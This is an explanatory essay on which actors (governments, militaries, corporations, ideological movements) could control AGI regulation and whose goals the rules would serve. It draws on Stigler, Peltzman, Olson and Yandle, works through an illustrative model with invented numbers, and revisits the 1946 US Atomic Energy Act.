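# Who Would Control the Regulation of AGI, and Whose Goals the Rules Would Serve

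## The question, the candidates and the ways to control a rule

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Regulating it would mean setting rules for the people who build, sell and use such systems, including which tests they must run, what they must disclose and what they may not build. Whoever writes those rules will have aims of their own. Four kinds of candidate have a motive and some means to control the rules: governments, militaries, corporations and ideological movements, meaning groups that organise around a belief about what advanced AI should become. It matters which of them prevails, because rules that look similar can give the same knowledge to very different people. One rule might require developers to report a dangerous capability to a defence ministry, for example, while another might require them to publish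 it.

### AGI, regulation and two kinds of control

AGI is loosely defined. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe it as systems that perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including new ones, and they admit that the sharp line between AGI and "narrow" AI is a simplification. They also report AI researcher Ben Goertzel's argument that every attempt to set criteria for AGI has failed, and that governments are therefore unlikely to regulate it because of speculative long-term risks. A law cannot regulate AGI without a test for it, so drafters use a stand-in, and whoever chooses the stand-in also decides whom the law covers. One example is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

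*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) describes regulation in the conventional, narrow sense as action by a state or group of states to control economic actors through mandatory legal rules, with monitoring and coercive enforcement. The paper is about a wider sense, which includes the voluntary standards that companies and campaigning organisations write, separately or together, for international business. The wider sense matters for AGI too, because a company's own safety policy may be the only rule on some questions. Self-regulation, in which companies write and enforce their own rules, has an uneven record. Abbott and Snidal note that some firms adopted largely symbolic codes of conduct to head off binding law, and that critics exposed some of these as shams. They also note that business supports regulation when it makes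 trade easier, and that individual firms back rules that profit them. A company's support for or opposition to a rule is therefore weak evidence about whom the rule serves.

Formal control is the legal power to adopt, enforce or block a rule. Effective control is the ability to decide what the rule says or does in practice, whoever signs it. A regulatory system can deliberately give the two to different groups. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a treaty proposed by Wilson, under which a body of experts would judge whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI research. If the experts agreed that there was, the member states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it for a time. The states would therefore have formal control of any ban, but the experts would decide when it began.

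*Advanced AI governance*, a literature review that maps who can shape advanced AI and how, makes a related distinction between a "lever", which is a tool that an actor can apply, and a "pathway to influence", which is a way for someone without the lever to influence someone who has it. For example, if a legislature has the power to license AI developers, that power is a lever, and a trusted adviser to the committee chair has a pathway to influence how it is used. On a technical question, the adviser may affect the decision more than the legislators do.

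### How early writing on AGI risk saw the regulator

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, first published in December 2014, collects proposals for dealing with AGI risk, including several for who should regulate it. The American judge Richard Posner wanted a federal board to review dangerous research and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Yampolskiy had proposed panels modelled on the university boards that oversee medical and social research, with powers ranging from supervision to bans. Carl Shulman suggested that machine intelligences could one day inspect countries for treaty violations and report only those, which would protect state secrets. The law professor John McGinnis preferred that government fund research into safe designs rather than regulate AGI development.

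These writers worried a good deal about whether regulation could work. A single country that stayed outside might be enough to cause a catastrophe, AGI might be easier to develop in secret than a nuclear weapon, and limits in one place could tempt a rival to hurry. They hardly discussed what the regulator itself would want. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the problem two sentences near the end of their discussion. They concede that they have assumed regulation would be effective and pursue humanity's common interests, whereas lobbying and interest groups strongly affect actual legislation. They add that many established groups would have an economic interest in pushing AGI forward or holding it back, which makes the success of regulation uncertain. They still favour regulation, mainly because an arms race seems to them one of the worst possible outcomes, but concede in their conclusion that practical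 hurdles might make it infeasible.

The brevity probably follows from how they framed the problem. Early in the survey they note that AGI could give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it, but they set this aside to concentrate on systems that behave in unexpected and harmful ways even when their owners mean well. Assuming that the owners mean well makes it easy to overlook the regulator's intentions.

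Five years later, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) put the actors' motives at the centre of its analysis. It modelled the politics of what Leung calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have vast economic value and a substantial effect on national security. The model has three actors (the state, firms and researchers), each defined by its goals, resources and constraints. The state depends on firms for access to the leading technology, because global corporations driven mainly by commercial incentives have displaced the state-funded laboratory. Firms depend on the state because it shapes their legal environment.

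Leung checked the model against aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography in the United States, then predicted that legislation would constrain AI firms more and that they would face more pressure to serve national defence. Some firms would sell to the state with little friction. Researchers would lose political influence, despite the employee protests at AI firms that were then in the news. The state would gain control through tools such as export controls. Three cases from one country are a weak basis for a forecast about the world, but the predictions are specific enough to be tested, unlike most writing on the subject.

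### The life of a rule

A rule passes through roughly five stages, from setting the agenda to granting exemptions, and a candidate with strong influence at one stage may have none at the next.

Agenda-setting means deciding which problems and options policymakers consider at all. It requires no legal authority, so all four candidates can take part. Abbott and Snidal trace public support for stricter rules on multinational firms to revelations about sweatshops and child labour, and to disasters such as the Bhopal chemical leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Campaigning organisations turned these events into demands. Armed forces and their suppliers can also shape the agenda by drawing attention to threats. *Advanced AI governance* cites the US military-industrial complex's role in keeping alive the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap", supposed Soviet leads in the Cold War that turned out to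 be myths. Chance also plays a part. The same review lists a *Mission: Impossible* film among the things that deepened President Biden's concern about AI before he signed an executive order on it in 2023.

Drafting favours people who understand the technology, and for AGI most of them work for companies. Drafting also continues after the vote. In the European Union, legislators wrote the AI Act, but three European standards organisations are responsible for setting the accompanying technical standards, and technical experts can take part in standards work directly. *Advanced AI governance* uses the term "para-regulation" for cases where a standards body establishes the concepts and terms on which later regulation builds, without imposing a duty on anyone. Movements can influence drafting by supplying advisers or worked-out proposals, and a military can do so through threat assessments that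 no outsider has the clearance to dispute.

Formal control is easiest to see when a rule is adopted. Legislatures vote, presidents sign or veto, countries ratify treaties, and courts can strike down the result. Companies and movements have no vote, nor does the army in a democracy, so they have to influence those who do. Governments may also dispute which of them gets to adopt the rule. Under preemption, a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, which can remove a strict rule without replacing it ("floor preemption" displaces only weaker state laws). In the United States, the president, Congress and the states have been fighting over preemption. An executive can also act without a new statute. *Advanced AI governance* lists American options that include export controls, secrecy orders, emergency powers and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct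 private industry for national defence. The most extreme option on the list is nationalisation, in which a government takes ownership or direct command of AI developers or their projects.

Enforcement determines how much of a written rule takes effect. An agency needs staff, money and information about what happens inside the companies, and it relies heavily on the companies themselves for that information. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that rules may achieve little if developers follow only the letter of the law and privately think the fears are overblown, so persuading governments may not be enough. Outsiders can also enforce rules through lawsuits, leaks and investigative journalism. A large customer, such as a defence ministry, can write conditions into a contract and enforce them without a regulator, because it can stop buying.

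An exemption can be introduced at any point, as a clause in the first draft, a later waiver or a deadline that is repeatedly postponed. For militaries this may be the most valuable stage, since an army with a national security exclusion need not care what the rest of the law says. Companies ask for thresholds just above their own size or for research exceptions. Secrecy can also create an unwritten exemption, because inspectors cannot check a project they are not allowed to know about.

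### Four candidates, none of them a single actor

The table lists each candidate's means and goals. The goals are those that observers usually ascribe to the candidate, and they are starting assumptions to be tested against the evidence.

| Candidate | Levers over a rule | Goals usually ascribed to it | Where it divides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Statutes, executive orders, court rulings, licences, export controls, research funding, nationalisation | Public safety, economic growth, an edge over rival states, staying in office | Legislature and president; one agency and another; national and state governments |
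| Militaries | Procurement, secrecy, threat assessments, exclusion of suppliers | Superiority over adversaries, dependable supply, freedom to use what they buy | Armed services, intelligence agencies, civilian defence officials |
| Corporations | Technical expertise, lobbying and election money, work on standards, their own safety policies, the threat to move elsewhere | Profit, market share, freedom to release products, predictable rules, sometimes a stated mission | Rival developers; chip makers and cloud providers; managers, shareholders and staff |
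| Ideological movements | Ideas, open letters, protest, lawsuits, donors' money, members who take jobs in companies and government | Preventing catastrophe, speeding up progress, protecting rights, keeping AI open to all | Camps that want opposite things |

The parts of a government rarely all want the same thing. *Advanced AI governance* lists separate levers for legislatures, executives, judiciaries and expert agencies, and some of these work against each other. For example, courts can review drastic measures that an executive takes in the name of AI risk. A state government may also matter beyond its borders, as California's does, because companies that sell there may adjust their conduct everywhere.

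Writing on AI governance usually treats militaries as part of the state. Leung counts defence among the state's interests, and *Advanced AI governance* groups the British Ministry of Defence with the other departments. This section treats militaries separately because a defence ministry buys and uses AI as well as belonging to the government that regulates it, and those roles conflict whenever a safety rule would delay a weapon. Defence ministries also have tools that civilian departments lack or seldom use. In the United States, one of these is the supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that bars a supplier from defence work on security grounds.

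Corporations differ by their place in the market. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models of its time) can afford compliance costs that would put a smaller rival out of business, while a chip maker benefits when everyone buys more chips. Inside each firm, staff can put pressure on management, for example through strikes and walkouts, and shareholders can vote out a chief executive.

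Disagreements among movements were already deep in the literature that Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed. Some writers wanted a worldwide regime to hold AGI back, and others wanted to develop it openly. The researcher Hugo de Garis suggested that on a cosmic scale it might not matter if machines replaced humanity. People with such different ideas of a good outcome would write different rules, even if they all described their goal as safety.

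Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a further candidate in *The Digital Gorilla*. They argue that some advanced AI systems now function as centres of power in their own right, alongside people, the state and enterprises. This is a functional claim, which requires no view on whether the systems are conscious or count as persons. For the control of rules, it matters mainly when rules are drafted. They write that agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and carry out policy. If they are right, the system's supplier may gain some effective control over the text without lobbying anybody. A corporation would still hold that control, at least for as long as the supplier determines how the system behaves.

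Their division of power into five kinds (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) is useful even if we reject the extra actor. Election money is economic power, and technical expertise is epistemic power. A movement with neither votes nor much money may have narrative power, the ability to supply the story lawmakers use to understand a problem. A statute rests on authoritative power. Physical power belongs mainly to armies and, in a different way, to whoever holds the computing hardware. A government can have great authority and still depend on companies for nearly all its knowledge of AGI, in which case the people who formally control the rules are likely to differ from those who control them in practice.

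### Five features that reveal whose goals a rule serves

Motives are hard to observe, and nearly every actor claims to serve the public interest. The text of a rule is easier to examine, but a text that favours somebody does not prove that they arranged it. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves a private interest at the public's expense because that interest influenced the regulator, so showing it requires evidence of both the influence and the benefit. With that caution, five features of a rule are worth examining.

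1. Who is covered. A rule can attach to a model, a developer, a use or a quantity of computation. The EU's AI Act, in the account of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, sorts systems by the context of their use more than by their capability, so scrutiny falls on particular products and tends to arrive after the developer has settled the design. They think that this leaves the concentration of power further upstream comparatively unexamined.
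2. Who is exempt. An exclusion for defence suggests that security officials had a say, and one for small firms may reflect either their lobbying or a legislator's wish for competition. The breadth of the clause helps to tell a considered exception from a favour.
3. Which harms the rule names. Data protection law treats harm as a violation of an individual's rights, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object that this leaves little room to contest what AI systems do to public debate as a whole. A rule that names only foreign misuse, or only mass casualties, likewise shows whose fears reached the drafters.
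4. Who sees the information. Test results can go to the public, to a civilian regulator, to an intelligence agency, or nowhere outside the company. Each choice strengthens a different party in the next argument over the rules.
5. Who enforces. The enforcer may be an independent agency, a minister who can be told to look away, private citizens with a right to sue, or the company's own board. The size of its budget and of its penalties belongs here too, because a developer with billions in revenue can treat a small fine as a running cost.

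## What theories of regulation predict

The text of a rule can show whom it favours, but to judge whether that party arranged it, we also need a theory of how interests shape law. Economists and political scientists developed several by studying railways, oil, trucks and airlines, most of them between 1965 and 1983. Each theory also implies something about the rules for AGI and who will be content with them.

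### Regulation in the public interest

*General Theories of Regulation*, a survey, sorts the field into public-interest, Chicago and public-choice theories. In public-interest theories, governments regulate because markets sometimes work badly. The usual grounds listed in the survey include unbalanced markets, missing information, public goods and external effects (costs or benefits that fall on someone outside a transaction). Several of these grounds would apply to AGI. A developer that releases a dangerous system collects the revenue while strangers bear much of the harm, and a customer cannot easily tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

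If this view is right, the rules should depend on how dangerous a system is. A system would face the same tests whoever built it, and a military project would be exempt only where openness would itself endanger the public. The rules would also tighten as evidence of harm came in. But the view can accommodate almost any outcome. George Stigler pointed out in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that its adherents treat regulations that injure the public as trade-offs for some other social goal, or as occasional lapses.

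### Stigler: industries acquire their regulation

Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, started from the state's power to coerce, which no private party has. An industry that can direct this power can raise its profits. His central claim was that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. He acknowledged that some rules burden the industries they apply to, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, but thought them exceptional.

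An industry may want four things from the state: cash, barriers to new rivals, price-fixing, and measures that hurt substitutes or help complements (products that people use together with its own). Powerful industries often choose something other than cash, even though cash looks the most attractive. American oil refiners had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. Stigler argued that refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted.

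He therefore proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted any new trunk lines since its creation in 1938. Between 1945 and 1959, the number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell from 20,788 to 15,923, although trucking firms filed about 41,000 new applications in those years.

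Voters put up with this because learning about it is rarely worth their effort. Holding a ballot on every issue would be very expensive, so they elect representatives to decide on all issues, and an oil quota costs each voter too little to be worth studying. Refiners have a strong reason to study it. They give political parties votes and resources such as campaign money in return for favours, and a legislator who refused ten large industries would face ten well-funded efforts to replace him.

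Stigler tested part of this on truck weights, which every state limited by the early 1930s. Railways had reason to want low limits. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the 48 states, limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long (so that trucks took less of the railways' business) and where roads were good. These three factors accounted for half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. Road quality fits a theory of private interests slightly less well, because Stigler included it to capture the public's concern about damage to the highways, and the statistical evidence for its effect was about as strong as for that of farmers' trucks. His second test, on when states began to license occupations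 such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, which he admitted were not robust.

Applied to AGI, Stigler's theory predicts that established developers will welcome licensing of large training runs, or required tests so costly that they work like licences. They will seek limits on substitutes, such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They will also seek public support for complements, such as power stations for data centres. Stigler allowed an exception: an industry prefers cash to entry controls when newcomers could not expand supply much anyway. This may matter for AGI, because if a shortage of chips and engineers already keeps rivals out, frontier developers need licensing less and have more reason to ask for subsidies and government contracts.

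Stigler did not expect the largest firms to get all the benefits of regulation, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily consumption, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. An exemption for small AI developers would therefore not be evidence against his theory.

Carrigan and Coglianese note in their book chapter *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", which is now widely associated with it. A retrospective essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses and gives Stigler's most famous line as the main example. A harder objection is that within ten years of the article's publication, Congress had opened airlines and trucking, his best examples of closed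 entry, to new competitors. Stigler's theory has trouble explaining why these industries lost their protection, because it holds that industries acquire regulation and keep it.

### The test of European data protection

Stigler's claim is about both the effects of regulation and its causes. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the handling of personal data since May 2018, is a useful test of the part about effects because it applies to digital firms of every size.

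Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors that supply services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, the sites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. The sites were more likely to drop small vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall rise had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit, and find that the number of new apps entering the store fell by half in the following quarters.

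Stigler would have expected both results, which also fit an older American pattern. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and that many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. The drug and banking rules may still have done more good than harm.

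This evidence does not show that large firms arranged the rules, because compliance has fixed costs, such as a legal department, that a big company spreads over more customers whether or not it lobbied. The evidence supports Stigler's claim about the effects of regulation, although one of the measured effects mostly wore off within a year. It leaves his claim about the causes untested. Fixed costs may also give large firms less of an advantage at the frontier of AI, since a company that can pay for one of the largest training runs can usually pay to have the resulting model tested. The costs would mostly burden smaller firms that adapt or resell models, if the rule covers them.

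### Peltzman and Becker: why no group gets everything

Peltzman gave Stigler's argument a mathematical form in 1976, and it leads to a milder conclusion. His regulator wants to stay in office. As Peltzman (1989) put it in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, the theory presumes that politicians, like everyone else, are self-interested maximisers. The regulator in the 1976 model maximises a majority:

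M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here M is the regulator's net majority, N is the number of potential voters, and n is the number who gain from the rule. The other N − n voters pay for it. The variable f is the probability that someone who gains supports the regulator, minus the probability that they oppose, and h is the net probability that someone who pays opposes.

The probability of support, f, rises with each gainer's net benefit, g = (T − K − C)/n. Here T is the total that the rule transfers to the gainers, K is what they spend on softening the opposition, and C is the cost of organising them, which grows with their number, n. The probability of opposition, h, rises with t, the rate at which the rule taxes the payers, and falls with z = K/(N − n), the amount spent on persuading each of the N − n payers.

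The winning group should therefore be small, because each extra member lowers g and raises C. The group also never gets all it wants, because each further increase in t wins the regulator less additional support and provokes more additional opposition. He stops where the two balance, so a regulated price lies between the competitive price and the one a monopolist would choose. Peltzman also concluded that regulation favours producers more in a slump and consumers more in a boom.

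AGI developers have very few votes, so n·f is close to zero for them unless they spread the gains to shareholders, construction workers and the towns that tax data centres. Otherwise they must reduce h, the opposition. The model predicts heavy spending on persuasion, rules that give the companies part of what they ask for, and harsher treatment during an industry boom than after a crash.

In 1983 Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, modelled regulation as a contest between interest groups rather than a politician's choice. Each group spends on political pressure, and what it obtains depends on how efficiently it produces that pressure compared with its opponents. The deciding factor is deadweight cost, the part of one group's loss that nobody else gains. When a subsidy is wasteful, taxpayers lose much more than the recipients receive, so taxpayers push back harder and recipients gain less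 from further pressure. When a rule corrects a real market failure, its supporters gain more than its opponents lose, which gives them an advantage. Becker could thus use one mechanism to explain both why governments correct market failures and why they favour the powerful.

For AGI, this implies that blunt and wasteful rules will not last. Hospitals would oppose a ban that also stopped useful medical systems, while few people would oppose a cheap test aimed at the dangerous capability. The same reasoning implies that favours to the industry will take the least wasteful form available.

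Economists have assumed Becker's model more often than they have tested it. In *Do interest groups compete?*, Ando tested it on additions to the American endangered species list. Interest groups responded to what they stood to gain or lose, but the results did not support the model's strategic prediction that a group's pressure depends on its rivals' pressure. The study therefore supports the model only partially, and its setting has little in common with AI.

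### Olson and Wilson: who can organise

Stigler's and Peltzman's accounts of why small groups win rest on an argument about organisation from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson disputed the common belief that people who share an interest will naturally act on it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did not contribute. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference, so a rational, self-interested member leaves the work to others, even if everyone agrees about the goal. Large groups act only when someone can compel the members or offer a separate benefit to those who contribute. Olson's main example of compulsion is trade unions with compulsory membership.

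In a small group, by contrast, one member may gain enough to justify funding the effort alone. Even then, the group usually does less than would be best for it. Olson also noticed a "surprising tendency" for small members to exploit large ones, since the member with the most at stake pays most of the cost while the others share the benefit.

Olson's theory predicts that a handful of frontier developers will organise easily, with the largest paying a disproportionate share, while the billions of people whom AGI would affect will hardly organise at all. The theory offers less guidance about ideological movements. Olson accepted that altruistic people might act for a common goal, but he thought this usually had no practical importance in economic matters, and he said his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. Many people in the movements around AGI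 believe that the survival of humanity is at stake, and some give up income for the cause, so they look more like members of a religious group than an economic lobby.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and their benefits fall on a few people or on many, which gives four patterns. The last column gives examples for AGI.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's name | Usual politics | A possible AGI rule |
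|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Spread | Majoritarian | Parties and public opinion decide | A broad tax that gives everyone a share of AGI's gains |
| Spread | Concentrated | Client | Beneficiaries lobby quietly and few people resist | Protection for developers against lawsuits |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group | Organised sides fight and bargain | Payments from developers to publishers for training text |
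| Concentrated | Spread | Entrepreneurial | Someone must rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster | Compulsory safety tests for frontier developers |

Wilson's scheme predicts that developers can get a liability shield without a shock, but that compulsory tests will need one, along with a politician willing to exploit it. One law can mix these patterns, as when a strict testing law passed after an accident contains a defence exemption that few people outside the ministry noticed.

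Scholars and advocates can disagree about where a rule belongs in the table. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler and Olson to AI and argues that technology-specific statutes are client politics because they concentrate their benefits on incumbents and spread their costs. He opposes most new AI legislation and prefers general law, such as liability for harm. A supporter of safety tests would answer that the incumbents bear the costs. Who is right depends on whether the rule costs the leading companies more than it costs the firms that might overtake them, which can differ from one statute to the next.

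### Yandle: the same law with two kinds of supporter

When Bruce Yandle joined a White House office to review proposed regulations in 1976, he expected to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), written while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, he explained this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws shut down their competition. Politicians can give the bootleggers what they want while talking only about the Baptists' reasons.

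Yandle also concluded that regulators try to make their own jobs easier, which includes avoiding mistakes, keeping enforcement simple and not angering legislators. They therefore like simple, uniform rules. A compute threshold suits such regulators well, because it is a single number that an official can check without judging how dangerous a model is.

In the politics of AGI, campaigners who fear catastrophe could be the Baptists, and established developers who would gain from a licence could be the bootleggers. Officials who warn about a foreign rival could be the Baptists for an export control that also helps a domestic supplier. The theory predicts that a rule is most likely to succeed when its moral and commercial supporters can accept the same text. A licence that newcomers cannot afford satisfies both groups, while a cap on the size of everyone's next model might satisfy only the campaigners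 and so be much harder to pass.

The theory is loose, and in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* Yandle called it "perhaps novel but crude". With enough imagination, one can find a bootlegger behind any law, and finding one does not make the Baptists wrong. But the theory can explain deregulation, which was hard to explain with Stigler's account. Yandle argued that regulation lasts until something changes its value to the parties, such as new technology, a shift in costs or better information. Microwave and satellite links weakened AT&T's hold on telephone service, and higher energy prices made the roundabout routes of regulated trucking too expensive. AI techniques change within months, so a rule that protects today's leading AI companies may become useless to them sooner than the trucking licences did to their holders.

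### A worked example: one strictness, two motives

If Baptists and bootleggers can support the same law, we may not be able to tell from the law alone whose goals it serves. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem.

Let s be the strictness of an AGI rule, from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest possible). Company profit is 100 − 60s, so it falls from 100 to 40 as the rule tightens. Public harm is 80(1 − s)², which falls from 80 to zero, and the first steps remove the most. Strategic delay, the ground lost to a rival state, is 50s², which starts slowly and reaches 50. A regulator gives these the weights a, b and c and maximises

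a(100 − 60s) − 80b(1 − s)² − 50cs².

The best s is where a slightly stricter rule would no longer help. Setting the derivative to zero gives −60a + 160b(1 − s) − 100cs = 0, and therefore

s = (160b − 60a)/(160b + 100c).

The table applies this formula to four regulators. Its last two columns show the result if better tools halve the cost of compliance (from 60 to 30) and if a setback for the rival state instead halves the cost of delay (from 50 to 25).

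| Regulator | Weights (a, b, c) | Strictness s | If compliance gets cheaper | If delay matters less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | (1, 1, 1) | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Company-led | (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Security-led | (0, 0.5, 2) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Safety-led | (0.25, 2, 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The company-led and security-led regulators choose almost the same rule for different reasons, so an observer could not tell them apart by strictness alone. The company-led regulator keeps the rule loose to protect profits and ignores the rival state. The security-led regulator considers only the rival state and the public.

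Changes in circumstances distinguish the two. Cheaper compliance makes the company-led regulator much stricter and leaves the security-led one unchanged. A weaker rival has the opposite effect. A public scare is less informative, because doubling the potential harm would tighten both rules, to 0.63 and 0.44. How a rule responds to changed circumstances is therefore better evidence of motive than how strict it is on any one day. Real rules also differ in ways that a single number doesn't capture, such as whom they exempt and who sees the test results.

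### Where AGI strains the theories

Stigler studied thousands of trucking firms under 48 state governments, whereas only a few companies can train frontier models, and this affects what his theory predicts. He thought that the smallest industries could hardly enter politics without some special advantage, because the cost of obtaining a law does not shrink in proportion to the industry. He also conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into its campaign. Frontier AI has large revenues and few firms, so it should be able to afford a campaign on both counts. But it has few votes, and it is unclear from his theory how far money can make up for them. With so few firms, the industry may also lack a single interest, because a rule can favour one developer over its closest rival and make the main conflict one between companies.

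In Stigler's political market, an industry obtains favorable regulation in exchange for votes and resources. AI developers can also offer knowledge, which his account of the exchange leaves out. Dickinson cites the argument that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate new technologies comprehensively, and so turn to experts from the regulated industry. An official in that position may adopt a company's own test of danger in good faith, because no other test exists. The company's view then becomes the rule without the company giving anything in return. Stigler's remedy for a compliant agency was to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the industry. That would do little to help an honest official who cannot check what the company tells him. Giving the agency its own laboratory and engineers might help more. Yandle,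 who gave individual regulators some credit, thought that informed people such as Alfred Kahn, the economist who ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, had made a very great difference to deregulation.

AGI's military value is another difficulty for Stigler's theory, which treats the state mainly as a machine that private groups use. A state that wants AGI for its armed forces is a customer with its own purposes, and it may override or protect the industry for reasons unrelated to campaign money. Stigler dismissed national defence as the reason for the oil quotas with a joke, but his argument is still useful. He pointed out that if defence had been the real aim, a tariff would have been more economical, because the treasury would have kept the money that went to the refiners. When officials justify an AGI rule on security grounds, one can likewise ask whether a cheaper measure would have given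 the same protection, and who profits from the difference.

The theories are least reliable when catastrophe is possible, because they all assume that the people who lose out will survive to object. Voters remove a party that has become too greedy, taxpayers oppose waste, and new information shows consumers what a regulation costs them. These corrections come too late if the harm is irreversible, and people not yet born cannot apply any political pressure. The smooth curves in the worked example also fail here because they assume that slightly stricter rules always bring slightly more safety.

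The risk of catastrophe also changes what the companies want, because their owners and staff would be among the victims. They may still not be careful, since each developer might prefer that all of them slow down but gain nothing by slowing down alone. Olson concluded that a small group in this position may take some voluntary action but will usually stop short of what would be best for it, and compulsion is one of his remedies. A developer that asks the government for binding rules may therefore be a bootlegger seeking protection from competitors, or it may want the state to enforce a restraint that the companies cannot keep by themselves. A developer that wants restraint should accept a rule that limits its own next model, so its response to such a rule helps to distinguish it from one seeking protection, which has reason to prefer a rule that burdens only its rivals.

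## Historical cases: nuclear energy, cryptography and genetic engineering

The theories of regulation grew mostly out of industries such as trucking, where the dangers were familiar and little was secret. AGI has more in common with nuclear energy, cryptography and genetic engineering, which were new, had possible military uses and worried some of the people who worked on them. In the United States, a different group prevailed in each case. Civilian officials took control of nuclear energy from the army, companies and academics loosened an intelligence agency's controls on cryptography, and biologists wrote most of the rules for their own experiments.

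### Nuclear energy

In the autumn of 1945, the US Army controlled nearly all important nuclear technology, including the plants and secrets of its wartime Manhattan Project. Companies such as DuPont ran plants under contract but had no nuclear business of their own to protect. The contest over the peacetime law was therefore mainly among the army, the scientists who had built the bomb, and elected politicians.

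The War Department acted first, drafting the May–Johnson bill, which reached Congress in October 1945, according to the Nuclear Museum. The American Physical Society writes that the bill would have given a commission of military and civilian experts control over all forms of atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wanted tight security. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the House of Representatives that only government control could prevent misuse. President Truman urged Congress to pass the bill quickly.

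The scientists disagreed about the bill. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found it acceptable, Oppenheimer with some misgivings, but many of their colleagues at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not. According to the US Department of Energy, the opponents wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over. Some even talked of breaking the army's security rules to force a showdown, according to TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE*, a report from the period.

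These scientists had few votes and little money but enormous prestige. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes an article that called them "awesome creatures". They lobbied in Washington, wrote to Congress and talked to the newspapers. In Chicago they recruited a law professor, Edward Levi, who argued that the government could not support a bill that passed judgment on how best to do research.

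The campaign led Truman to withdraw his support, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill. Its first version represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Groves thought it was weak on security and, according to Atomic Archive, objected to civilian custody of the weapons. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946. The act transferred authority from the army to a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC).

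The final text suited the scientists less than the first version. In February 1946 the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada alarmed Congress, which turned a section on spreading information into one on controlling it. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covered weapon design, the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Anyone who passed it on to injure the United States could face the death penalty, a much harsher punishment than in the May–Johnson bill. An amendment by Senator Arthur Vandenberg also gave the armed forces a liaison committee to advise the AEC.

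The scientists thus got formal civilian control, but not the wider access to information that was a large part of why they had campaigned. The May–Johnson commission would also have included civilians, so the slogan "civilian control" exaggerated the difference between the two bills.

While Congress debated the Act, the United States also proposed putting nuclear energy under international control. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear work, starting with uranium mining, and inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should first ban and destroy the weapons, and settle inspection afterwards.

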